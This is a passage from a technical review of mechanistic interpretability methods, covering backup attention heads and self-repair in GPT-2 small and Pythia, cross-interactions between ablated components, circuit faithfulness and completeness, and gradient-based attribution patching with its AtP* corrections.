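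The straight lines are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers acknowledge some curvature in the data, and a quadratic curve predicted the held-out doses considerably better than a line. They respond that adding a quadratic term hardly changes the slopes, but their doses are symmetric around zero, so λ² is nearly uncorrelated with λ and even a large quadratic term would leave the slopes almost unchanged.

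The nested design can also make a neuron with a sharp threshold appear to respond linearly. Suppose a neuron is silent while the core is on the "true" side of the midpoint and becomes steadily more active as the core moves further to the "false" side. At any nonzero dose, the core is on the "true" side for one prompt of the pair and on the "false" side for the other, so only one prompt activates the neuron. The difference between the neuron's two activations is therefore exactly proportional to the dose. A threshold anywhere other than the midpoint would produce a bend.

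The main IOI results avoid this problem because they take the partner's activation from a run without a dose. When the researchers used the factual task's method instead, all ten heads passed rather than seven, as we would expect if that method hides curvature. Even the stricter version allows the coefficient of λ² to be as large as the slope.

A straight line does not rule out interaction either. A counterweight that operates only on the clean prompt responds in proportion to the head it opposes, but how strongly it opposes that head depends on the prompt. In the factual task, the slopes for true and false statements agree closely (rank correlation 0.83), but both come from the same two activations of the downstream unit, so their agreement is not independent evidence. In IOI, the dose experiment used only swapped names, so it did not test the prompts with unrelated names on which Vaidyanathan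 and colleagues found large interactions.

Models with two core neurons add another complication. If each core had an independent linear effect on the downstream units, the effects would add exactly. In Mistral, changing both cores at low doses produced a larger response than the sum of changing each alone. Gemma shows no such excess. Changing both produced an average response of 0.43, and changing each alone produced 0.34 and 0.13. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess in Mistral to the signal that one core still carries when they change only the other. The excess could arise even in a linear network if the unchanged core became stronger to compensate. It could also mean that some units respond fully only when both cores fail, which would be closer to a backup.

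Some heads may also matter mainly after others are removed. The summed slopes of the six backups that the dose experiment could reach predict a rise of about 0.26 logits at a neutral dose, far less than the 1.11 that *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured across all eight. This gap does not prove that a switch exists, because the dose experiment left name mover 10.0 free and the two studies used different measures and ablations. However, the fitted lines do not explain the gap either.

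A head can be inactive in the intact model without being a switch. Suppose the prompt leads a later head to write 1.5 logits towards the right name, but the name movers' signal reduces this by 1.5, so the head writes nothing in the intact model. If the name movers lose a tenth of their output, the head writes 0.15 logits, and if they lose all of it, the head writes 1.5. In an ordinary ablation this head looks exactly like a backup, but its response is linear and involves no interaction. A few of the Llama units show this balance, although their contributions are only a few thousandths of a logit.

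We can tell the possibilities apart by changing the name movers gradually and also inserting their clean output into a baseline run:

| Later head | Name movers slightly weakened | Name movers' signal removed | Clean name-mover output in a baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady counterweight | Opposes the answer slightly less | Writes nothing | Opposes the answer |
| Balanced head | Starts to support the answer | Supports the answer | Opposes the answer |
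| Backup with a threshold | Does not change | Supports the answer | Writes nothing |

Such an experiment should control all three name movers together, with several doses close to +1, where a threshold would be easiest to see. The baseline prompt should contain both names but make a third person the subject, so that copy-suppression heads can still attend to the name they suppress. The researchers should record each later head's output directly, with the normalization factor fixed. They should also fit each prompt separately, because backups that activate at different doses on different prompts can average to a straight line.

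Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Their evidence supports standing opposition as one common cause of apparent repair, but does not show that it explains all apparent repair.

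## Effects of several components together

A backup head matters because of what it does when another head is missing, so measuring components one at a time cannot fully describe it. Researchers have to ablate several components together and compare the joint damage with the damage predicted from separate ablations. The joint damage can be much larger or much smaller than predicted.

### Why separate effects do not add up

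The drop from noising a head includes the effect of every path through that head. A path that runs through two heads is counted twice when the heads are noised separately, but only once when they are noised together. The separate effects may therefore not add up to the joint effect, even in a purely linear network, where the interaction between each component and the rest of the stream (INT) is zero.

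Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the discrepancy the cross-interaction, or xINT. Write Y_0 for the outcome of the clean run, Y_A and Y_B for the outcomes after noising component A or B, and Y_AB for the outcome after noising both. Then:

xINT(A, B) = Y_A + Y_B - Y_AB - Y_0

Y_0 - Y_AB = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more once the other is gone. A negative one means that each matters less.

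In the IOI circuit, the cross-interaction is positive for some pairs of heads and negative for others. Noising name mover 9.9 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.294, and noising backup head 10.2 alone lowers it by 0.052. Their cross-interaction is +0.146, so noising both lowers it by 0.492. S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5 have separate effects of 1.214 and 1.082, which add up to 2.296. Their cross-interaction is -0.503, so noising both lowers the logit difference by only 1.793. Head 8.6 uses the repetition signal that 5.5 helps to produce, so their separate effects include some of the same loss.

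For a larger set C, the decomposition has one extra term for every subset of two or more components:

Y_0 - Y_C = sum of TIE(M) over every M in C + sum of xINT(T) over every subset T of C with at least two members

xINT(T) = -[sum of (-1)^(|T| - |R|) × Y_R over every subset R of T]

Here |T| is the number of components in T, and the subsets R include T itself and the empty set. The alternating signs subtract the effects already attributed to smaller subsets. In the sum of all the terms, every outcome except Y_0 and Y_C cancels, so the decomposition is exact for any network. But the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have more than 67 million cross-interactions, so in practice researchers measure the effect of the joint ablation directly or treat groups of heads as single components.

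In a linear network, the cross-interaction of two components is simply the effect along the paths through both, with its sign reversed. This has an awkward consequence for studies of compensation. Consider again the two invented networks in which a head writes 3 logits and a later head either cancels half of that or makes up any shortfall below 1.5 logits. This time, we also ablate the later head:

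| Later head | Intact | First head ablated | Later head ablated | Both ablated | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady counterweight | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Backup | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The cross-interaction is the same in both networks, although only the backup breaks the no-interaction assumption, so a positive cross-interaction is not enough to identify a backup. Ablating only the later head distinguishes the two networks, because this raises the output by 1.5 logits if the head is a counterweight and has no effect if it is a backup.

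### Groups of heads in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with unrelated names as the baseline. The logit difference fell by an average of 3.68. When they noised only the 26 heads of the circuit, it fell by an average of 4.75. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, noising only the circuit caused the larger drop.

The other 118 heads account for this. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally help. But once the circuit is noised, noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference between these effects, or -2.52.

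The effects of individual heads inside the circuit can also change sign. The next table gives the drop in the logit difference from noising each head, before and after noising the three name movers. A negative value means the head lowers the logit difference.

| Head | Label | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | -1.25 | 0.27 |
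| 11.2 | Backup | -0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11.9 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | Backup | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 9.0 | Backup | -0.02 | -0.02 |

The effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 barely change, so by this measure they are not backups for the name movers. The two documented backups that gain most, 11.2 and 10.2, are not among the four that behave like ordinary name movers. The effect of 10.7, a suppressing head, changes most, which fits the earlier point that reduced opposition also produces a positive cross-interaction.

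### What this does to faithfulness scores

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's performance survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write it as a difference:

F = Y_0 - Y_outside

A score of zero is best, and the IOI circuit scores 1.44 logits. The score is the joint effect of noising the 118 heads outside the circuit, so it includes every cross-interaction among them. Choosing the heads with the highest individual scores does not guarantee the most faithful circuit of a given size. Adding a head can even worsen the circuit's score, for example if the head opposes the right answer and the heads that would offset it remain outside.

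Faithfulness also measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is working. The same heads favor the wrong name when the circuit fails, which cannot be inferred from the score of 1.44. A circuit with a perfect score may still omit components that can do the task. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, because noising the other does not reduce performance.

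Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Wang and colleagues required a complete circuit to respond to any knockout in the same way as the full model. Later researchers often use a simpler test, removing the circuit from the model and checking whether performance collapses. In the example with two sufficient heads, the model would still work without the one-head circuit, which would show that the circuit is incomplete.

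### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these cases as logic gates. Suppose a component receives two inputs, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the baseline prompt. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and an ADDER outputs their sum.

| Gate | Loss from noising one input | Gain from denoising one input | Loss from noising both | xINT |
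|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Noising one input at a time misses the inputs of an OR gate because the other input keeps the output at 1, as with the earlier pair of heads that could each produce the answer alone. Denoising one input at a time misses the inputs of an AND gate because the other input stays at its baseline value, and one clean input isn't enough to produce the output.

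Most methods for finding circuits automatically rely on noising. A greedy search, which tests connections one at a time, finds only one input of an OR gate. It discards the first input because removing it doesn't change the output, and then keeps the second, which has become essential. The resulting circuit depends on the order of the search. Methods that estimate every effect from gradients in the intact model can miss both inputs.

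According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest faithful circuit contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, judged by what happens when it is removed, contains every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that meets one of these criteria will therefore leave out inputs that the other requires.

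One proposal is to run the search for connections with both noising and denoising, keeping the same number of connections each time. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds to OR gates, and those that both find to ADDERs. A test of these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR connections mostly came from heads with the same role in the circuit, while AND connections tended to come from heads with different roles.

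At equal size, the combined circuits were more complete than circuits from noising alone and varied less between random seeds, but they were not noticeably more faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is largely theoretical. The labels also depend on how many connections the researcher keeps. Name mover 9.9 has a PIE of 2.58 and a TIE of 0.29, so it could count as an input to an OR gate under a strict cut-off and to an ADDER under a lenient one.

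Cross-interactions in the IOI circuit do not always fit these gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. An AND gate would produce this sign, but so would a linear chain in which one head feeds another. Noising either head in such a chain removes the whole effect, as with an AND gate, but denoising either head restores it.

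A positive cross-interaction can also be misleading, because it doesn't always mean that two heads are alternatives to each other. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive cross-interaction, but the negative name movers do much of their harm only when the S-inhibition heads are working. Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm from the negative name movers, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits for 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for 11.10. The cross-interaction is positive because the path through both heads lowers the logit difference.

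### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that one cause can mask the effect of another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. In both cases the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so removing one cause at a time would show no effect from her throw.

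Backup heads are an example of preemption, because the name mover produces the effect and the backup would produce it if the name mover were removed. Mueller expects single ablations to find the preempting component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, since with a perfect backup, ablating either head alone would change nothing. Noising in GPT-2 small comes close to the perfect case, ranking name mover 9.9 only twelfth among all heads and making name mover 9.6 look harmful.

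Overdetermination requires two components that are both active in the intact model. If both write directly to the logits, their contributions add, so ablating either one measures its share, apart from changes in normalization. One can mask the other's effect only if a later component saturates, so that a second input hardly changes its response. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model and thought that the effects of simultaneous causes would usually add. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found do not establish overdetermination, because a preempted backup would also pass their test. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether both components already write their signal in the intact run.

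Some evidence suggests that MLPs share functions. In the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes a year, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLPs separately and in pairs. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. They conclude that the two MLPs overlap in function. The excess would also appear if MLP 2 cancelled part of what MLP 1 writes, so this result alone does not establish overlap.

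*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger figure for small four-layer transformers trained to sort numbers. Ye selected components with large gradients but little individual effect. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points, or 14 times as much.

This ratio compares the joint drop with the average single drop instead of the sum of the single drops. If Ye ablated two components at a time, as the method description suggests, their single drops would sum to 6.2 points, and the joint drop is about seven times that. The results varied widely across the ten trained models. In one, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, while in two others accuracy fell to zero.

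The outcome measure may also have contributed. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right. A model's margins can shrink considerably before any answer changes, so two interventions whose effects on the logits simply add could each leave accuracy almost intact but together destroy it. The experiment shows that testing components one at a time can badly underestimate their joint importance, but it doesn't show that the components compensate for one another.

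### Removing the primary heads first

Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because a researcher can ablate the components already known and look for others that begin to matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this idea into a score. The researcher supplies a set S of primary heads, such as the three name movers, and then tests every other head u:

1. Ablate u alone and record how the logits change across the whole vocabulary.
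2. Ablate all of S and record the new logits.
3. Ablate u as well as S and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

score(u) = size(z_S - z_Su) - size(z_0 - z_u)

Here z_0 is the intact logits, and the other subscripts show which components the researcher has ablated. The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit equally has a size of zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head also scores zero if ablating it has the same effect before and after the removal of S.

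The underlying change in u's effect on the logits is the sum of all the cross-interactions that link u to one or more heads in S. The method measures this sum without calculating its terms separately, using two runs per candidate and two shared runs.

The paper also proves that some common measurements of the intact model cannot identify a perfectly dormant backup. In its example, the output is:

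output = q + (1 - q) × b

The primary heads set q to 1, and removing them sets it to 0. The backup's activation, b, is 1 throughout. A third head's activation, n, is also 1 but never affects the output. While the primary heads work, the output is 1 regardless of b and n, so ablating either has no effect and the gradient with respect to each is zero. Once the primary heads are removed, the output equals b, so ablating b reduces it to 0. No score based only on activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model can distinguish b from n.

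Real backups are not completely dormant, and other methods can also detect them. The study measures success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. The 94% and 67% given earlier are AUCs of 0.941 for conditional co-ablation and 0.665 for the strongest gradient-based score from the intact model. But ranking heads by how closely their output strength varied with that of the name movers reached 0.93 without removing anything. Ranking them by their attention to the correct name reached 0.96, although this requires knowing what name movers do.

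Comparing the states before and after removal matters more than how the researcher measures the effect. Ranking heads only by their effect after removal gave an AUC of 0.758, because heads that were already important before removal also scored well. A gradient method reached 0.938 by subtracting each head's score before removal from its score after removal.

An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many errors at the top of the list, since only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups. The top eight contained four backups, and the top 20 contained six. The labels also come from an experiment that removed the name movers, which favors a method that also removes them. As a check, the researchers chose five apparently dormant heads using only measurements of the intact model, and the method recovered them with an AUC of 0.983.

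The earlier control, which removed other sets of three heads, is stronger evidence that the score responds to the right circuit. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. When they removed these sets, the AUC for the documented backups averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

Joint ablation confirms that the name movers and backups compensate for each other. In this study, ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven lowers it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the two separate effects combined.

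The researchers also ran the earlier freezing test on other sets of heads. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their intact outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But freezing the top eight heads by a gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, even though none of them was a documented backup. A large drop therefore shows that the frozen heads' responses matter, but not that those heads are the missing backups.

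The same study also weakened the name movers gradually, which bears on whether backups switch on at a threshold. The table gives the average output strength of the documented backups, relative to the intact model:

| Share of name-mover output removed | Backup output strength | Drop from also ablating one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
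| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise in nearly equal steps. This supports Ahmad and colleagues' view that these heads respond gradually, although here too averaging could hide thresholds at different points.

Outside this well-studied circuit, the evidence is weaker. The researchers tested four types of primary head with three prompt forms each, and compared the scores with the loss from freezing each head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. Even for the name movers it was 0.204, so the score is a weak guide to how much of the repair most heads do. In tests on induction heads in eight other models, a gradient-based score from the intact model did about as well on average as this score.

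### Why two studies disagree about the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* treats all eight documented heads as a backup branch, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that three of them hardly respond when the name movers are removed. Neither paper explains the difference, but they measure different things.

The most important difference is probably the outcome measured. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure only the logit difference between the two names, while the conditional score includes changes to every token. For each documented backup, less than 1% of the effect behind that score lies along the difference between the names. A head that raises the logits of both names equally, or changes the logits of unrelated words, can therefore score highly without affecting the logit difference.

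The ablations also differ. Zero ablation removes any constant output that later layers rely on, while paired noising keeps any output that a head writes identically on both prompts. A head could therefore appear to become more important under zero ablation because later layers no longer receive its constant output.

In both studies, the eight heads become more important as a group. Their individual gains in the noising experiment sum to 1.06 logits, but head 11.2 accounts for more than half of this and head 10.2 for about a quarter. An AUC does not show this concentration because it depends only on the order of the heads. Measuring both outcomes under both ablations, on the same prompts, would show how much of the disagreement is due to the choice of outcome and how much to the choice of ablation.

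### Interventional effects with several mediators

Epidemiologists also have to divide an effect among mediators that influence one another, often without knowing which comes first. In 2017, Stijn Vansteelandt and Rhian Daniel extended interventional effects to this case. For two mediators, let G1(a) and G2(a) be separate random draws of each mediator under treatment a, and let J(a) be a joint draw, which takes both values from the same person. The total effect then has four parts:

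| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | E[Y(a, J(a'))] - E[Y(a', J(a'))] |
| Indirect effect through M1 | E[Y(a, G1(a), G2(a'))] - E[Y(a, G1(a'), G2(a'))] |
| Indirect effect through M2 | E[Y(a, G1(a), G2(a))] - E[Y(a, G1(a), G2(a'))] |
| Mutual dependence | {E[Y(a, J(a))] - E[Y(a, G1(a), G2(a))]} - {E[Y(a, J(a'))] - E[Y(a, G1(a'), G2(a'))]} |

The last part captures any change in how the mediators vary together. Suppose that patients recover exactly when two enzymes are both active, and that each enzyme is active in half of the patients with or without the drug. Without the drug, the enzymes are independent, so both are active in 25% of patients. With it, they are always active in the same patients, so both are active in 50%. The drug therefore raises recovery by 25 percentage points. The direct effect and both indirect effects are zero, so the mutual-dependence term accounts for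 all 25 points.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, adapted these effects to train neural networks. Their system adds a layer to an existing network, with one vector for each human-readable concept, such as "climb" for an aircraft or "has yellow belly" for a bird. The output depends only on these vectors, so there is no direct effect. Training penalizes the model if an absent concept affects the output, if the present concepts do not reproduce the correct output, or if the concepts' separate contributions do not add up to their joint effect. They tested the system on aircraft control, simulated driving and bird classification.

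The last penalty discourages the kind of non-additivity that makes attention heads hard to study. However, researchers can apply it only while training the model, and the mediators are concepts that the designers chose. In a language model that has already been trained, researchers have to measure the existing interactions.

On a single pair of prompts, each attention head has only one clean output and one baseline output, so joint and separate draws are identical and the mutual-dependence term is exactly zero. The term therefore would not measure compensation, and the cross-interaction is included in the indirect effects instead. If head 9.9 is M1 and head 10.2 is M2, the effect through 10.2 is its ordinary noising effect of 0.052. The effect through 9.9 is 0.440, which is its noising effect of 0.294 plus the whole cross-interaction of 0.146. Reversing the order would generally give a different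 split.

Across many prompts, the term could measure something that ordinary patching does not. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 usually copy the same name, but drawing their activations separately would often make them copy different names. Comparing joint with separate draws on clean and baseline prompts would show how much of the model's performance depends on the two heads agreeing. But even a joint draw comes from another prompt and may conflict with the rest of the residual stream, in which case the four parts no longer sum to the effect of changing the prompt. Ablating both heads on the same prompt is a better way to test whether one compensates for the other.

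## How to correct direct and indirect effect estimates

When a backup makes a head look unimportant, a researcher might want to know what the head contributes in the intact model, what the model would lose without it, what the head could do alone, or what would replace it. Each question has its own estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, so a better experiment would not recover a single true effect. The first correction is therefore to check that the reported quantity matches the estimand for the researcher's question.

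### Matching the question to the estimand

| Question | Estimand | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What does the head contribute in the intact model? | Its effect when backups cannot step in | Noise the head with backups frozen at their clean outputs |
| What would the model lose without it? | TIE | Noise the head and let everything respond |
| What could it do alone? | PIE | Denoise the head |
| What would replace it? | The growth in another component's effect once the head is gone | Noise the two separately and together |

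An engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation needs to know how much performance drops after the backups compensate. A small drop is then the correct result, and adding back what the backups restored would overstate the effect of the deletion. The experiment should replace the head's output with the value that deletion would leave, which is usually zero, instead of its output on a baseline prompt.

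To explain how the model normally finds the answer, we should treat each later component according to what it does in the intact model. A backup should be frozen, because the extra output it produces when the head is ablated is not part of normal operation. A counterweight should stay free to respond, because it already cancels part of what the head writes in the intact model. Freezing it would make the estimate include output that never reaches the logits.

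The third question matters for moving a behaviour from one prompt to another, and the fourth for disabling a behaviour, since a backup component could still produce it after the obvious head is removed.

### A procedure for one component

1. Choose clean and baseline prompts that differ only in the feature under study and match token by token. For IOI, this choice alone can make the interaction large or small.
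2. Run the clean, baseline, noised and denoised passes for each pair, and record the TIE, PIE and INT of every pair as well as the averages.
3. Measure the direct contributions of the head and of everything downstream in the clean and noised runs, using the clean run's normalization factor for both. Components that contribute more in the noised run are possible backups.
4. Noise the head again with those components frozen at their clean outputs.
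5. Noise each suspected partner alone, then together with the head.
6. Repeat the main measurements with other replacement values, including some between the clean and baseline outputs.

Gupta and colleagues took useful precautions with the third and fourth steps. They used one set of prompts to choose which heads to freeze and another to measure the effect, so that chance fluctuations in the first set could not inflate the result. They froze the smallest set of heads that covered 90% of the positive attention response. To compute error bars, they resampled whole sentence templates instead of single prompts, since prompts from one template tend to give similar results.

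Suppose an invented head and one suspected backup give these results, in logits:

| Run | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | 4.0 |
| Baseline, Y(a') | 0 |
| Head noised, Y(a, M(a')) | 3.2 |
| Head denoised, Y(a', M(a)) | 2.5 |
| Head noised, backup frozen at its clean output | 1.7 |
| Backup noised | 3.9 |
| Both noised | 1.6 |

The first four rows give the mediation effects:

TIE = 4.0 - 3.2 = 0.8

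PIE = 2.5 - 0 = 2.5

INT = 0.8 - 2.5 = -1.7

The negative interaction is a reason to look for a backup, but other mechanisms could produce it. Freezing the suspected backup lowers the noised outcome from 3.2 to 1.7, so its response accounted for 1.5 logits. Noising only the backup lowers the clean outcome by 0.1, so it helps slightly in the intact model. If it were a counterweight, noising it would have raised the outcome.

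The joint run confirms this. Once the head is noised, also noising the backup costs 3.2 - 1.6 = 1.6 logits instead of 0.1. The growth of 1.5 is the cross-interaction:

xINT = 3.2 + 3.9 - 1.6 - 4.0 = 1.5

The head therefore contributes 4.0 - 1.7 = 2.3 logits in the intact model. Without the head, the backup would replace 1.5 logits and the model would lose 0.8. The head alone could supply 2.5.

Freezing and joint noising give the same estimate here because the head has the same effect whether the backup is held at its clean or its baseline output. The two estimates can differ in a real network. For the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a loss of 0.57 logits from freezing and a cross-interaction of 0.72 from joint ablation.

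We need one more run before we can say that the backup explains 1.5 of the 1.7 logits of interaction, because INT compares noising with denoising and we have frozen the backup only during noising. In that run, we would denoise the head with the backup frozen at its baseline output. If the outcome stayed at 2.5, the interaction without the backup's response would be 2.3 - 2.5 = -0.2, and the claim would hold.

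The head's direct contribution helps to interpret the 2.3-logit effect. If the head directly contributes 2.3 logits more on the clean prompt than on the baseline, the other downstream responses are absent or cancel out. If it contributes only 1.0 more, the remaining 1.3 reaches the output through later components, and the direct contribution alone would understate the head's role.

Finally, if the whole network responded linearly, replacing the head's output with the midpoint between its clean and baseline values would give an outcome of 3.6. An outcome near 4.0 would mean that the network compensates almost completely for a partial loss, and that the TIE poorly predicts the effect of small changes in the head.

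### What freezing costs

With nothing frozen, noising a head measures the TIE. With every later component and the normalization factor frozen, it measures only the change in the head's direct contribution. Between these two cases, the estimand depends on which components the researcher froze, so a "repair-corrected" effect is hard to interpret without a list of them.

Freezing the backup also puts the network in a state it never enters by itself. The backup's output is what it would be if the head were working, while the rest of the residual stream reflects the head's failure. Later layers may respond to this combination in ways unrelated to the original computation. Grant and colleagues described this as the problem of hidden pathways.

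When Gupta and colleagues froze only the selected backup heads in Pythia-2.8B, the drop in the output grew from 0.476 to 1.316 logits, well above the 0.888 that the ablated heads had written directly. The ablation may also have damaged later components, or the frozen outputs may have conflicted with the rest of the residual stream and caused new damage. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

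Gupta and colleagues used two helpful controls. They froze heads that had barely responded, to check whether freezing is disruptive in general, and they replaced clean values with identical clean values, which should change nothing. They also remeasured the removed contribution in every condition. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 0.756 to 0.707 logits when they froze the responding heads, so the damage was not exactly the same in the frozen and unfrozen runs.

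Joint noising creates a state that is no more natural, since it combines baseline outputs from two heads with a clean prompt. But the two methods create different artificial states, so agreement between their results is better evidence than either result alone.

### Gradient estimates for many components

The procedure needs several runs per component, which is affordable for 144 heads but not for every neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a single 1,024-token prompt for Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching (AtP), which replaces the noised run with a linear approximation:

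TIE ≈ [M(a) - M(a')]ᵀ × (gradient of Y with respect to M in the clean run)

The gradient measures how the outcome responds to a very small change in M. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once.

Subtracting a baseline-gradient estimate of the PIE from a clean-gradient estimate of the TIE doesn't give the interaction, because the difference also includes curvature in the component's own effect. Suppose Y = M², with M equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the baseline, and nothing else affects Y. The TIE and PIE are both 1, so the interaction is zero. But the clean gradient gives an estimate of 2 and the baseline gradient gives 0, so the estimated interaction is 2.

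Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which AtP misses important components. The first is saturation. When only one key varies, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of its score. If the score falls from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. AtP's linear approximation predicts a fall of only 0.015, about 3% of the real change, because the curve is nearly flat at 6.

The correction in AtP\*, an improved method, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the computation after them. For a query, it combines the baseline query with the clean keys, recomputes the softmax, and multiplies the change in weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. It handles keys similarly. The correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

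The second situation is cancellation, which directly involves self-repair. Suppose noising a component has a direct effect of -2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.8, for a total of -0.2. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes -2.0 + 1.98 = -0.02, a tenth of the true value. Components that the network repairs well are therefore especially easy to miss with this approximation.

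GradDrop, the other part of AtP\*, disrupts the cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, which is the gradient version of freezing the layer at its clean output. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because a component's estimate is zero in the pass that blocks its own layer.

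If the example comes from a 24-layer model and the whole indirect effect runs through one other layer, the pass that blocks that layer gives 2.0 and the other 22 passes give 0.02 each. The score is (2.0 + 0.44) / 23, or about 0.11. That is about five times the AtP estimate and might be enough for a researcher to notice the component, but it equals neither the total effect of 0.2 nor the direct effect of 2.0. GradDrop is useful for screening but does not correct the size of an effect.

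Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly with single pairs of prompts. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest noising effects and confirm each one by actually patching it. By this measure, AtP beat every alternative they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, the softmax correction removed most of the serious misses among attention components.

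For neurons on the same prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of AtP's three largest misses. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if later layers repaired most of the loss. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why AtP missed it.

In the AtP\* paper, GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts. The paper recommends the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair. For a larger set of pairs, it recommends using only the softmax correction for attention components and plain AtP for neurons. It evaluates how well the methods rank components, but gives no evidence about how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones.

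They also offer a check for effects the screening missed. The researcher patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect still hidden. The comparison is unbiased only if effects add up, which they don't for some components, including backups.

Even if AtP\* estimated the TIE perfectly, it would give a low score to a head whose backup works well. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their target gives less weight to components when later ones compensate for them. GradDrop is also a poor way to find the backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, it ranked them well only when the researchers compared its scores before and after removing the name movers.

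### When softmax hides an attention score

Compensation can also happen inside a single head. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair. They give the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same information. If an ablation removes the attention score of one position, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if the ablation removes both scores.

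They prove that gradients have the same problem. Let r_j be the attention score of position j, w_j its weight after the softmax, z an output logit, and g_j the gradient of z with respect to w_j. Raising r_j raises w_j at the rate w_j(1 - w_j) and lowers every other weight w_k at the rate w_j × w_k. Adding up the consequences for the logit gives:

∂z/∂r_j = w_j(1 - w_j)g_j - sum of w_j × w_k × g_k over every k other than j

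Because the weights sum to one, 1 - w_j equals the sum of all the other weights, so the expression simplifies to:

∂z/∂r_j = w_j × sum of w_k × (g_j - g_k) over every k other than j

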